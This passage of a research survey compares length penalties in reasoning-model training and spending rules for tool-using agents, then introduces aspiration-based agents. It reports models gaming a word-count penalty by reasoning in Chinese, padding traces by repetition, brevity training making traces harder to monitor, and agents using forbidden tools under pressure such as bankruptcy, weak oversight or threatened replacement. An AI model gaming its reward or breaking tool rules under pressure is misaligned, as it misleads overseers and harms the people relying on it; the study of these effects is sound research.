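so the shortest answer scores 0.5 and the longest −0.5. A correct answer earns this score, multiplied by a weight, on top of its reward for being right. A wrong answer gets the score only if it is negative, so it loses reward for being long but gains nothing for being short. Arora and Zanette instead maximize

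c(1 − α × f),

where f rises from 0 to 1 as an answer gets longer compared with the other correct answers to that problem, and α, which is less than 1, sets the strength of the penalty.

Comparing answers in this way avoids penalizing hard problems just because they need more tokens, but the pressure to be brief never eases. Suppose the model's answers to a problem range from 3,000 to 10,000 tokens. Under the Kimi rule, the shortest scores one point higher for length than the longest. If the model's answers later range from 300 to 310 tokens, the rule still gives a full point for saving ten tokens. With a fixed penalty per token, saving those ten tokens would earn almost nothing. The relative penalty therefore works more like resource minimization, because it always favours the shortest correct answer in the group, however short they all are.

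Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, tried an exact target. They added an instruction such as "Think for 512 tokens" to each problem, with a number T that varied from 100 to 4,000, and used the reward

c − 0.0003 × |T − n|.

An answer that misses the target by 1,000 tokens loses 0.3, whether it is too long or too short. The rule therefore doesn't reward brevity itself. If the model can solve a problem in 300 tokens and the prompt sets a target of 3,000, it gets a higher reward by writing another 2,700.

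Their second version sets a maximum length. A correct answer earns

α(T − n) + 0.5,

limited to between 0 and 1, and a wrong answer earns nothing. This looks like a resource cap but isn't quite one. If α is again 0.0003 and the maximum is 2,000 tokens, a correct answer of exactly 2,000 tokens earns 0.5, one of 1,000 tokens earns 0.8, and only an answer of about 333 tokens or fewer earns the full 1. Aggarwal and Welleck intended this, because they wanted the model to save tokens whenever it could.

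ThinkPrune uses a true cap. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* that it cuts off every training answer at a fixed length and gives a reward of 1 if what remains is correct. An answer already under the limit gains nothing by getting shorter. *FrogNano* (2026) uses a softer limit for a model that writes software. Successful work receives a reward of 1 if it uses up to N tokens. If it uses a larger number n, the reward is 1 − α ln(n/N), so using twice the allowance lowers the reward by about 0.69α.

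### When a guess beats a solution

Suppose a model can guess the answer to a problem in 200 tokens and be right 20% of the time, or work it out in 8,000 tokens and be right 90% of the time. The table shows the average reward for each. In the third row, the worked solution gets the full penalty and the guess gets none.

| Reward rule | Guess | Worked solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 off per 1,000 tokens, on every answer | 0.18 | 0.10 |
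| 0.1 off per 1,000 tokens, on correct answers only | 0.196 | 0.18 |
| At most 0.2 off, on correct answers only | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| Cap of 10,000 tokens | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Cap of 4,000 tokens | 0.20 | 0 |

When every answer is penalised for its length, training favours guessing. Penalising only correct answers reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it in this example, because a correct guess keeps almost all its reward while a correct worked solution keeps only a fifth. Training favours the worked solution once the penalty also has an upper limit, as in Arora and Zanette's design. A cap on tokens works just as well if the worked solution fits within it, but otherwise fails completely.

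In Arora and Zanette's design, a guess that is right with probability p can beat a solution that is right with probability q only if

p > q(1 − α).

With α at 0.2 and q at 90%, the guess would have to be right more than 72% of the time. This threshold protects accuracy well on hard problems, but less well on easy ones. If a quick answer is right 95% of the time and a careful one 99%, an α of 0.05 can be enough to favour the quick answer. Choosing it gives up the safety margin that a resource minimizer gives up, since the quick answer fails five times as often.

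Arora and Zanette prove that their penalty does not reduce accuracy in an idealized case. They assume that the model can learn to give any answer to any problem with probability 1, and that at least one of those answers is correct. Unlike a real model, such a model never has to choose between saving tokens and being right, because it can give the shortest correct answer every time.

Penalizing length only in correct answers helps most clearly on problems the model can't solve yet. If a guess and a long attempt both fail, a length penalty on every answer still gives the guess 0.78 more reward. Training then teaches the model to give up early, and it may never discover the long solution. If wrong answers carry no length penalty, both attempts get a reward of 0 and the model has no incentive to stop trying. The Kimi rule only partly avoids the problem, since long failures still lose reward.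 *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* reports that an earlier method, Short-RL, made training more stable by penalizing length only in correct answers, and treats the reason as an open question. Part of the reason is probably that this keeps the model from learning to give up early on unsolved problems. *FrogNano* also applies its penalty only to successful runs, to avoid discouraging exploration.

### What the savings cost on easy and hard problems

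Arora and Zanette trained two small models distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on about 3,200 maths problems. They tested the models on GSM8K (grade-school problems), MATH (harder problems) and AIME 2024 (a competition for strong high-school students). The larger model, with 7 billion parameters, used about half as many tokens on GSM8K with similar accuracy. On MATH, its token use fell from about 4,000 to 2,800, and its accuracy fell by 1%. On AIME, a stronger penalty shortened its answers from 14,000 tokens to 9,000, with a 2% loss in accuracy.

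Part of this saving did not come from the penalty, because answers on MATH and AIME also got shorter when α was 0. Compared with that version, the model trained with an α of 0.2 used 77% fewer tokens on GSM8K and 22% fewer on AIME. It had therefore learned to shorten its answers most on the problems where it had been wasting the largest share of tokens.

The Kimi Team reported a larger loss on hard problems. Their short-reasoning model scored almost 17 points lower than their long-reasoning model on the AIME competition (60.8% against 77.5%), but less than 2 points lower on an easier set of 500 MATH problems (94.6% against 96.2%). The two models differ in more than the length penalty, so the loss can't all be attributed to the penalty.

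Aggarwal and Welleck trained two versions of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, one to reason for an exact number of tokens and one to stay under a maximum. They compared both with the same model trained with room for 4,000 tokens and no length instruction. Averaged over four maths tests, the exact-target version was about 1% less accurate than the comparison model, mostly because of AIME. The maximum-length version matched the comparison model overall and often used as little as half the tokens of the exact-target version, which uses the same number on every problem. On the 2025 AIME, the comparison model solved 25.4% of the problems, the exact-target version 22.5% and the maximum-length version 21.5%. With about 1,000 tokens, the exact-target and maximum-length versions both solved only about 12%. On MATH, the maximum-length version solved 78% with an average of about 540 tokens.

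Training a model to reason briefly works much better than interrupting it. An earlier method, s1, enforced a token budget by cutting the model off or inserting the word "Wait" to make it continue. At budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, Aggarwal and Welleck's models scored 20 to 25 percentage points higher than s1.

Some length penalties have little effect. In *The Halt Vector* (2026), a single penalty for all problems saved 5.9% of the thinking tokens on AMC, another maths competition. Correct answers took about 2,300 tokens on easy problems and 7,400 on hard ones, so no single budget suited both. An analysis of 3,000 stored problems suggested that a separate budget for each problem would give models much more to learn from. But in actual training, the single penalty beat every version with separate budgets.

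Other penalties do far more than the designer asked. Arora and Zanette found one cause in a standard step of reinforcement learning, which takes each answer's reward, subtracts the group average and divides by the group's standard deviation. If every answer in a group is correct, their rewards differ only in the length penalty. Suppose the rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1. The shortest answer is then α/2 above the average, the standard deviation is α/√12, and dividing one by the other gives

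(α/2)/(α/√12) = √3.

Because α cancels out, a designer who sets the penalty at 0.05 gets the same push towards brevity on such problems as one who sets it at 0.4. When Arora and Zanette included this step, answers quickly got much shorter and accuracy dropped sharply, so they left it out. Even without it, their largest penalty, 0.4, shortened answers so fast that the model probably couldn't adapt, and accuracy fell more than it did with smaller penalties.

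### Less checking, and ways around the count

Checking is an obvious thing to cut, since it usually confirms an answer the model already has. Aggarwal and Welleck found that, after adjusting for length, words associated with self-correction and verification were about twice as common in answers of 4,096 tokens as in answers of 512. Words for drawing conclusions were two to ten times as common in the longer answers.

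One of their examples shows how reasoning in fewer tokens can lead to a wrong answer. The problem required the square root of 104,976 + 186,624. When asked for 512 tokens, the model added these up as 391,600, took the root and answered 625.6. When asked for 3,600 tokens, it got the correct sum of 291,600, confirmed that 54² is 2,916, and answered 540. The model had set the problem up correctly in the short version, and redoing the addition would have taken only a few more tokens.

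*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports a related failure, in which researchers trained a model to imitate reasoning traces they had shortened by removing tokens that scored low on a measure of usefulness. Useful self-corrections sometimes scored low, so the method removed them along with the pointless detours, and the training failed. But shorter reasoning can also help. In *Entropy-Guided Reasoning Compression* (2025), a model whose reasoning had been shortened got some MATH problems wrong that it had previously got right, but got a fair number right that it had previously got wrong. The researchers think some of the deleted steps had misled it.

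A model could also appear to save tokens by moving its reasoning out of the trace and into the final answer. Aggarwal and Welleck found no sign of this. The ratio of thinking to solution stayed fairly stable across lengths, and short answers often gave little more than the result. But their reward counts the whole output, so moving text from one part to the other wouldn't have lowered the count. A reward that counted only the trace would better test whether models learn to do this.

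Models have learned to exploit a poor measure of reasoning length. Lewis-Lim and colleagues describe a 2025 study by MacDermott and colleagues in which models avoided a penalty based on word count by reasoning in Chinese. Chinese is written without spaces between words, so a program that counts words by looking for spaces would count very few. The measured word count fell, but actual resource use may not have.

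A model can satisfy a reward for longer reasoning, like one for shorter reasoning, without getting better at solving problems. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes a length-dependent reward that pushed the model toward longer answers when it was often wrong. With enough training, the model started to lengthen its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself instead of learning to solve them. Penalizing repetition shortened the reasoning and improved the results.

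### Whether people can still follow the reasoning

Safety researchers want to read reasoning traces because they may reveal that a model is cheating or relying on something it shouldn't. If brevity training removes or disguises that information, accuracy scores don't measure the loss.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues ran the most direct comparison so far. They trained three models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using ThinkPrune's cap, the exact target from *L1* and the relative price from *Kimi k1.5*. Their first test asks whether a trace helps an observer predict what the model will do next. Other language models see a question and the trained model's answer, and then guess its answer to a similar question, first without the trace and then with it. The score is the share of the remaining errors that the trace removes:

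(accuracy with trace − accuracy without)/(1 − accuracy without).

For Olmo3-7B before brevity training, the trace raised the observers' accuracy from 64.2% to 77.9%. That is a gain of 13.7 points out of a possible 35.8, or 38%. The table gives this score for each model and method.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 29.8% | 32.7% | 38.4% |
| Cap | 29.6% | 29.0% | 38.5% |
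| Relative price | 33.1% | 23.0% | 29.7% |
| Exact target of 512 tokens | 30.6% | 24.6% | 21.5% |
| Exact target of 1,000 tokens | 26.4% | 24.3% | 21.3% |
| Exact target of 3,000 tokens | 25.3% | 26.4% | 20.3% |

The cap did the least damage, leaving two of the models almost unchanged while shortening their traces by 42% and 29%. The relative length penalty usually cut more, by 65% on Qwen3-8B and 75% on Qwen3-4B, so the comparison somewhat favors the cap. But shorter traces alone don't explain the losses. Qwen3-8B became easier to predict with traces of about 350 tokens, while Olmo3-7B, which had the most generous target, lost 18 points with traces almost three times as long.

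The main cause was that the trained models contradicted themselves more often. One task was to predict from medical records whether a patient had diabetes. The original Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and ruled it out for 99% of the others, and its traces gave glucose as the deciding factor. After training with a target of 1,000 tokens, it predicted diabetes for only 91% of patients in the diabetic range, but also for about half of those in the prediabetic range and a quarter of those with normal glucose. Its traces still gave glucose as the deciding factor, but its answers no longer followed glucose reliably. A reader would find one of these traces clear but be misled about what the model would predict for the next patient. The effect varied considerably by task, and on some tasks the trained models became more consistent.

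In a second test, Lewis-Lim and colleagues changed the question in a way that might sway the model, and checked whether a monitor reading only the trace could tell. When the change was information about the user's own views, no trained model's score fell by more than 0.08 on a scale where 1 is best, even with traces up to 70% shorter. The trained models also didn't become more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. These results give little support to the idea that shorter traces hide what influenced a model's answer.

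Results were worse, mostly under heavy compression, on medical questions with a misleading hint, such as a claim that most colleagues favoured a particular wrong answer. Most trained models lost 0.1 or less, but with a target of 512 tokens all three lost more than 0.2. In that setting, the monitor judged that Qwen3-8B had ignored the hint in 40% of the answers that matched it, compared with 6% for the original model. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the hint but treated it as confirming a conclusion it had reached on medical grounds. The reduction in a model's usual trace length predicted the loss better than the final length did.

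Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared each trained model with the original, so some of the changes may come from the extra maths training rather than the length reward. They also left out long agentic tasks, because models of this size can't do them reliably. MacDermott and colleagues had found that their word penalty had no consistent effect on monitoring, but Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) found in toy tasks that penalizing traces above a fixed length made them harder to monitor.

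Reinforcement learning can also make reasoning unreadable without a length penalty. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove that a reward based only on the final answer sets no limit on how far the language of the trace can drift from ordinary human language, because any wording that leads to the same answers earns the same reward. Training on written examples does set a limit, because the model has to stay close to the examples. In their experiments, models drifted more under reinforcement learning when they had to learn something the starting model couldn't do. Strange or clipped wording in a trace is therefore weak evidence of pressure to be brief. To measure how much that pressure adds, a researcher would have to train the same model on the same problems with and without the length penalty, as Arora and Zanette did for accuracy.

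Longer reasoning traces aren't always easier to follow. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) counts shortness as one part of legibility, citing evidence that wordy reasoning burdens human readers and makes weaker models worse at overseeing stronger ones. When a trace tries the same method four times, its important step is about as hard to find as if it had been left out.

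### Effort settings and the model that results

Many companies now let users choose how much a model should reason, often with a setting such as low, medium or high. Users can't tell from a setting's name what the developer rewarded. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), on a model from the Korean company Naver, describes this training in unusual detail. The developers added the instruction "Think for maximum N tokens" to training problems, with N set at one of five levels from 1,024 to 16,384. They first trained the model for about 300 steps with Aggarwal and Welleck's exact-target reward, to teach it to control the length of its reasoning. They then used the maximum-length reward for about 100 steps, to make it reduce its reasoning "greedily" when possible. This last stage also rewarded the model for staying well below N, which a user reading the instruction would take to be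 only a cap.

The finished model doesn't necessarily try to use as few tokens as possible. During training, the reward made some kinds of answers more likely than others. When a user runs the model afterwards, no program scores the answer or penalizes its length. The model may just have picked up habits, such as stopping at the first answer or not trying a second method. It would then be like the doctor who uses three ready-made questions about heart attack patients. The models that learned to reason in Chinese didn't need to know about the word count either, because Chinese traces earned more reward and training made them more common.

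The evidence from trained models is consistent with this picture but doesn't prove it. Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained only on maths, but every method also shortened the models' reasoning on general-knowledge questions, as we would expect if the models had learned a habit. Aggarwal and Welleck's exact-target model missed the requested length by about 3% on average in maths and by 20–40% in other subjects. This could be because it had learned habits specific to maths, or because it was trying to hit the target but judged length poorly in other subjects. Their model is at least given a length to aim for in its instructions, unlike a model trained with Arora and Zanette's penalty.

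A better test would be to offer the trained model a way to save tokens that never came up in training, such as a tool that does the reasoning and returns only the result. A model that had only a habit of writing short traces would have no particular reason to use the tool on problems it could solve itself, whereas one that was minimizing its token count would use it whenever it could, like the agent that used 10 units on a helper to avoid 100 units of work.

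## Software agents working under a spending budget

Many language models have tools, mostly for things they can't do by reasoning alone, such as searching the web. A software agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It decides what to do, calls a tool, reads the result and decides again, until it has an answer or gives up. The tool calls and the tokens the model writes between them take time and often cost money.

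Suppose an agent has to find a hotel, and each search costs a cent. Its user can limit it to 100 searches (a resource cap), ask it to find a suitable hotel with as few searches as possible (resource minimization), or deduct points from its score for every search (a resource price). The agent learns which rule applies when the task begins, unlike a model that was trained to reason briefly. Researchers have tested all three approaches, though on different tasks.

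### Agents that leave most of their budget unspent

*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as an agent on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers take persistent searching to find. The agent had separate limits on how many searches it could make and how many web pages it could open. In the last row of the table, it also saw how much of its budget was left.

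| Limit on each tool | Correct answers | Searches | Pages opened | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2¢ |
| 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 1.3 | 8.0¢ |
| 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9¢ |
| 10, with the remaining budget shown | 12.8% | 8.5 | 1.1 | 6.8¢ |

When the search limit rose from 30 to 100, the agent made on average about half a search more per question. It stopped because it judged its answer sufficient or because it was stuck, which is closer to Simon's satisficer than to the consumer who spends all his money. But it was a poor satisficer, since almost nine in ten of its answers were wrong even though it had more than 80 searches left.

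Liu and colleagues showed agents their budget by adding a short note after every tool result, which listed the calls used and remaining and told the agent to make the best use of the available resources. With a limit of 10 calls, the note raised accuracy by 2.5 points. The agent did as well as one without the note and with a limit of 100, for 31% less money, but it spent 31% more than one without the note and with the same limit of 10. Knowing the budget made the agent use more of it, as we would expect of a maximizer with a cap. The wording probably contributed, and an instruction to use no more than necessary might have had the opposite effect, even with the same numbers.

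With a limit of 100, the note improved accuracy by 1 to 2.6 points for all three models on all three sets of questions. Some of these gains are no bigger than the variation between repeated runs.

A second experiment comes close to comparing a satisficer with a maximizer under the same cap. Liu and colleagues built a more elaborate agent that plans its search and checks each answer against the clues in the question. One version stopped at the first answer that passed the check. The other kept making new attempts until the budget ran out, and a language model then chose the best answer.

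| Questions | Stops at first answer that passes | Uses the whole budget |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 18.7% | 24.6% |
| BrowseComp in Chinese | 39.1% | 46.0% |
| Hard exam questions that need a search | 23.0% | 27.0% |

The maximizer did better every time because the check let wrong answers through. If every answer that passed had been right, further attempts couldn't have improved on it. When an agent judges for itself whether an answer is good enough, its threshold is only as reliable as its judgement. A designer who wanted to preserve the savings that come from stopping early could make the check stricter, for example by requiring two separate attempts to agree.

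These agents couldn't overspend, because the software ended the run when a budget ran out. We therefore can't tell from the results whether an agent would respect an unenforced limit.

### Finding the cheapest route

*CostBench* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2025) asked agents to reach a goal at the lowest total cost. The tasks are about travel, such as choosing a restaurant that fits a user's preferences, and each consists of steps that have to happen in order. Every step has its own tool, with a random price between 15 and 25. Other tools carry out several consecutive steps at once. Their price is the sum of the separate prices plus or minus a random amount, so a combined tool may be cheaper or more expensive than the separate ones. The agent sees all the prices.

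The table shows how often four of the models followed exactly the cheapest route and how often they got the right answer by any route.

| Model | Cheapest route, 5 steps | Cheapest route, 8 steps | Right answer, 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.5% | 74.8% | 91.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.7% | 35.2% | 91.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 33.6% | 6.3% | 88.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.3% | 5.3% | 85.3% |

The models differ little in how often they finish the task, but far more in how often they do so at the lowest cost. An agent needs only one working route to reach a threshold, but to find the cheapest route it has to compare that one with all the others. If every run of consecutive steps short of the whole task has its own combined tool, a five-step task has 15 routes and an eight-step task has 127. Qian and colleagues found that models did better when their written plans covered more of the possible routes,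 and that this coverage fell as the chains of steps got longer.

An agent that can run code would have little trouble finding the cheapest of the 127 routes, because a short program could do it from a list of 35 prices. The models in the table all date from 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher. The comparison between finishing and minimizing is more likely to hold for newer models than the percentages are.

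An agent can miss the exact minimum without wasting much. On the eight-step tasks, Gemini found the cheapest route less than half as often as GPT-5, but its average overspend was lower (0.127 against 0.311 on the measure Qian and colleagues used). When they left out runs with repeated or unnecessary tool calls, GPT-5's figure fell to 0.029, while Gemini's fell only to 0.116. GPT-5 usually chose the best route but sometimes paid for the same thing twice, whereas Gemini often chose a route that was slightly too expensive. A user who cared about the bill would have preferred Gemini, even though it would fail a strict demand for the minimum 65% of the time.

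The models also found the cheapest route more often when the prices of combined tools varied more. Large differences are easier to spot, as in Vaniver's example of the curtains and the satellite.

Prices sometimes changed without notice while the agent was working. In five-step tasks, this lowered GPT-5's rate of finding the cheapest route by about 20 percentage points and Gemini's by almost 40. In the hardest version, GPT-5 found the cheapest route only 35% of the time. When a tool stopped working and the agent got a message saying so, the two models' rates fell by only 5 to 10 points, even though the cheapest route usually changed more. The models seem to have had more trouble noticing the new prices than making a new plan.

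A cap would make price changes easier to handle. Suppose an agent has a plan that costs 150 and may spend up to 180. If new prices add 20 to the cost, the plan is still within the cap, and the agent can carry on. A minimizer has to compare all the remaining routes again, because another one may now be cheaper. The capped agent also has to watch prices, but it only needs to recalculate the cost of its own plan.

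### When the evaluator counts the cost

Cost can also be part of a score. Liu and colleagues added up each agent's spending after it had finished, so their BrowseComp results can be rescored with different values for a correct answer. If a correct answer is worth $1, the agent with a limit of 10 and no budget note earns an average of 10.3 cents per question and spends 5.2, for a score of 5.1. The agent with a limit of 100 scores 2.7, and the one that could see its budget scores 6.0. If a correct answer is worth 50 cents, all of them lose money, and an agent that attempts no questions scores highest. A designer who wants an answer every time therefore has to add a threshold.

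Spending more doesn't always buy a better result. Kapoor and Stroebl (2025) ran agents 21,730 times for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, using nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The runs cost about $40,000 in total, or just under $2 each. Higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most runs. In those cases, a rule that penalized effort would have saved money and improved accuracy.

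More recent evidence suggests that the best models can economize well. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently models use experimental compute, the computing power used to run AI research experiments. On eight open-ended research tasks, a model chose experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human expert attempt on each task, which means it would need about 43% of the compute to make the same progress. That estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The tasks were designed to give quick feedback and be easy to verify, which may overstate the models' efficiency.

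Opus 5.5 cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts, and Jaffe and Sherburn think it might do substantially better if it could spend as much money as the experts did. That may be worth the money, but it would move some of the cost from experiments to reasoning. If a score counts only experimental compute, an agent can improve its score by spending $20 on reasoning to avoid a $5 experiment, which makes the whole project $15 more expensive.

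If an evaluator scores an agent's costs only after the work is done, and the agent doesn't know about the score, the scoring doesn't push the agent to spend less unless developers later use the score to choose or train their agents.

### Whether scarcity leads agents to break rules

A tight budget may also lead an agent to take shortcuts that its instructions forbid. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 979 scenarios about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI systems that copy themselves or gain resources. The agent has a task and two simulated tools that could complete it. One tool is safe, but the agent's instructions forbid the other and describe the harm it would do.

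The safe tool never works. Each call returns an error message, and the agent learns that the fault lies elsewhere in the system. If the agent doesn't use the forbidden tool, it receives up to twelve messages of increasing pressure. Every scenario has six versions, each with a different kind of pressure. The table shows how often the agents used the forbidden tool at some point, averaged over twelve models.

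| Pressure | What the strongest messages describe | Used forbidden tool |
|---|---|---|
| Money | the organization is close to bankruptcy | 49.0% |
| Scarce resources | under 1% of computing power and one tool call left | 48.2% |
| Weak oversight | almost no chance of getting caught | 48.2% |
| Time | less than an hour to the deadline | 46.4% |
| Threats to the agent | its replacement is almost certain | 45.3% |
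| Offers of power | influence over nearly the whole organization | 42.8% |

Scarce resources led to misuse about as often as the other five kinds of pressure, which averaged 46.3%, less than 2 points lower. Even offers of power, which don't involve a shortage, led to misuse in almost 43% of cases. The time messages also mixed urgency with promises of extra resources, so they don't isolate the effect of a deadline.

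Individual models varied more. OpenAI's o3-mini used the forbidden tool in 41% of cases under scarcity and 29% under time pressure. Claude Sonnet 4 also used it most often under scarcity, at 17%, compared with 7% when offered power. But Gemini 2.0 Flash used it least often under scarcity, at 70%, compared with 76% to 83% under the other pressures. If models generally tended to cheat when resources ran short, more than a few of them should have shown it.

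The average violation rate was 18.6% without pressure messages and 46.9% with them. This difference overstates the effect of pressure, because agents had at most 12 turns without the messages and up to 156 with them. Sehwag and colleagues counted any use of the forbidden tool during a run, so longer runs gave agents more chances to use it. If each of the 13 rounds carried an independent 18.6% chance of a violation, 93% of the longer runs would include one even if the messages had no effect. The rounds aren't independent, since some scenarios are much more tempting than others, but the extra opportunities alone could explain a large rise. Sending another group of agents twelve neutral reminders instead would show how much of the rise is due to pressure.

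There is some evidence that the messages mattered. GPT-4o, for instance, made more than 90% of its forbidden calls immediately after receiving one. But a neutral reminder that the task was unfinished might have had a similar effect.

The scarcity was also not enforced, so an agent told it had one tool call left could still make many more. The experiment therefore tests how agents respond to claims about a shortage, which may differ from how they behave when calls really run out.

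Its most useful result for budgets is how often agents give up when they can't finish within the rules. GPT-4o declared the task impossible to complete safely and gave up in 52% of rounds, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 5%. A resource cap works only if the agent is as willing to accept failure as Armstrong wanted.

### Keeping a level within a range

An agent may have to keep working for a long time without doing too much. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested this in *BioBlue* with two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. They ran each model ten times on each task, for 100 steps per run.

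In the simplest task with a target range, the model controls a level inside a simulated body. At each step, it chooses how much to eat, which raises the level, and a random change then moves the level up or down. There is no penalty within 10 units of the target. Outside that range, the model loses 10 points for every unit between the level and the target. Both models largely succeeded at this task.

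The language models often failed when they had to control two independent levels at once. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both near their targets of 100 for several steps, then began to increase the second. It added 15 units at step 31 and 325 at step 99, and the level ended almost 11,000 units above its target. In another run, it managed both levels well for about 40 steps before the second drifted upwards, finishing 227 units too high.

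The scoring included a small reward for eating, one point per unit. This gave the model a reason to stay near the top of the range, and the instructions told it to "optimise for the best rewards", not just to stay within limits. But neither fact explains the runaway eating. At step 99, the model gained 325 points for eating and lost about 110,000 for being far above the target. It saw the reward and the penalty after every step, so even an agent that cared only about points should have stopped eating.

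Pihlakas and Kuriakose found a similar pattern when the models had to divide up to 10 units per step between two goals, with each further unit for a goal earning less than the one before. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave all 10 units to the first goal from step 11 onwards, and the totals ended at 1,076 and 154. In the last step, the 10 units earned less than one point, while the penalty for imbalance was 460. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that an explicit hint to balance the goals improved performance notably but didn't end the failures.

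In this task, the model could not exceed the limit of 10 units per step because the simulation rejected any larger amount. Even when the model ignored its penalties and pursued one goal far too long, it could never add 325 units in a step. If the same limit had applied to eating, the level in the first example could have risen by at most 1,000 units over the whole run, apart from random changes.

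The failures look like unlimited maximization, and Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that models may fall back on it when they are uncertain. They also suggest that the models continue patterns in their own earlier answers. A third task somewhat supports this second explanation. GPT-4o mini had to harvest potatoes that regrow faster when more remain. For the last part of one run, it repeated harvests of 2, 3 and 4 while the stock stood at its maximum of 20. Under the regrowth formula, it could have taken 5 every time and the stock would still have returned to 20. A maximizer would have taken the extra potatoes, so the repeated harvests fit better with a model copying its recent answers.

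The published examples don't show how often either model failed, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose them to illustrate types of failure and gave no overall rates. Larger and newer models may also behave differently. The results are still a warning for anyone planning to build agents around ranges, since a model can interpret a limit correctly, stay within it for 40 steps, and then stop responding to it.

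### A cap and a minimum on the same task

None of these experiments compares a cap with a demand for the minimum on the same task. Liu and colleagues used only caps, and Qian and colleagues asked only for the lowest cost. Their tasks and prices differ so much that comparing their results gives little evidence about which instruction is better.

The travel tasks in *CostBench* would suit a direct comparison, because the experimenter can calculate the cheapest route in advance. Each agent would do every task several times, starting afresh each time. The experimenter would tell it to spend as little as possible in one version, cap its spending at 100%, 110% or 150% of the lowest possible cost in others, and not mention cost in the last. With a cap at 100%, only the cheapest route passes, so the agent has to find the same route as the minimizer. Unlike the minimizer, though, it can stop comparing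 routes as soon as it finds one at the right price.

The experiment would also need to include a useful step that a minimizer might skip. Suppose the cheapest route costs 150, and the agent can pay another 20 to confirm that a restaurant is still open. The user would want this check, but the agent's instructions don't require it, so a strict minimizer skips it. The check brings the total to 170, which an agent with a cap of 225 can afford but one with a cap of 165 can't. The experimenter would record how often each agent paid for the check, what its tools cost, and how many tokens it used to choose a route. The token count matters because a minimizer might spend 10 on reasoning to save 2 on tools.

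Some tasks should be impossible to complete within the cap, and the software shouldn't enforce the cap. Those tasks would show whether the agent reports failure, overspends or uses a forbidden tool. Adding a helper whose work isn't billed would test whether the minimizer delegates its work more often than the capped agent does.

*CostBench* has 381 test queries, enough to detect fairly small effects. If capped agents skipped the check in 10% of tasks and minimizers in 20%, the difference would be about four times its standard error. If agents with a cap of 225 skipped the check as often as the minimizers despite having 75 units to spare, a tendency of the model would be a more likely cause than the instruction to minimize.

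## An agent given ranges to stay within, with nothing to minimize

An agent with a resource cap doesn't need to minimize its resource use, but it may still maximize something else. SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, is trying to build agents that do neither. These agents receive their goals as ranges, which the project calls aspirations. For example, a powerful AI that manages the climate would have to keep global warming between zero and two degrees without lowering world GDP, rather than maximize some function of temperature and economic output. Unlike a satisficer, an agent with a range also counts an overshoot as a failure.

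A range also leaves the agent much more freedom than a maximum does. Suppose an agent has a week to bring home apples. Each day it can add up to six to its stock by harvesting, or remove up to six by eating. It can finish with 42 apples, the most possible, only by harvesting six every day. But 965,644 sequences of daily changes end with exactly 14, and a range of 13 to 15 allows about three times as many. Heitzig and his colleagues want the agent to use this freedom to choose a safer plan.

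### Reaching a target on average

The simplest version of their design has one quantity, such as the number of apples, and one target for its expected total. At each step, the agent

- works out the lowest and highest expected totals it could still reach after each possible action
- gives each action its own target, the point in that action's range nearest to the current target
- picks an under-achieving action, whose target is no higher than the current one, and an over-achieving action, whose target is no lower
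- chooses between the two at random, with odds that make the average equal to the current target
- carries out the chosen action, sees what happens, and moves its target to the same relative position in the new range of reachable totals.

If the current target is e and the two actions have targets e₋ and e₊, the agent takes the over-achieving action with probability

(e − e₋)/(e₊ − e₋).

For example, a household robot might need to bring home an average of 2.5 apples per trip. It can stay at home, walk to the market, or take a bus that arrives before closing time on two trips out of three. At the market, it can buy one or two packs of three apples. Walking can therefore yield 3 to 6 apples, the bus 2 to 4 on average, and staying at home none. If the robot picks staying at home and walking as its two actions, it walks with probability 2.5/3, or 5/6, and buys one pack when it does, which averages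 2.5 apples.

The robot could also take the bus. Its target of 2.5 is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, so if it reaches the market, its new target is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75. It meets this by buying one pack three times in four and two packs otherwise. Since it reaches the market on two trips out of three, it again averages 2.5.

Heitzig and his colleagues proved that the expected total always equals the target if the target was reachable at the start and the agent's model of the world gives the right probabilities. The proof works backwards from the last step. The probabilities with which the agent chooses between two actions keep the expected total equal to the target, whichever two it picked, and moving the target in proportion keeps them equal whatever happens next. A similar algorithm uses a range instead of a single target and guarantees that the expected total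 falls inside it.

This guarantee covers only the average, so an agent told to restore the pre-industrial climate could meet its target by tossing a weighted coin between causing an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The project uses this example to show that the agent needs a sensible way to choose the two actions it randomizes between. Armstrong's doubly bounded satisficer had the same weakness, since it could also meet its limits by tossing a coin.

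### Cost as one more limit

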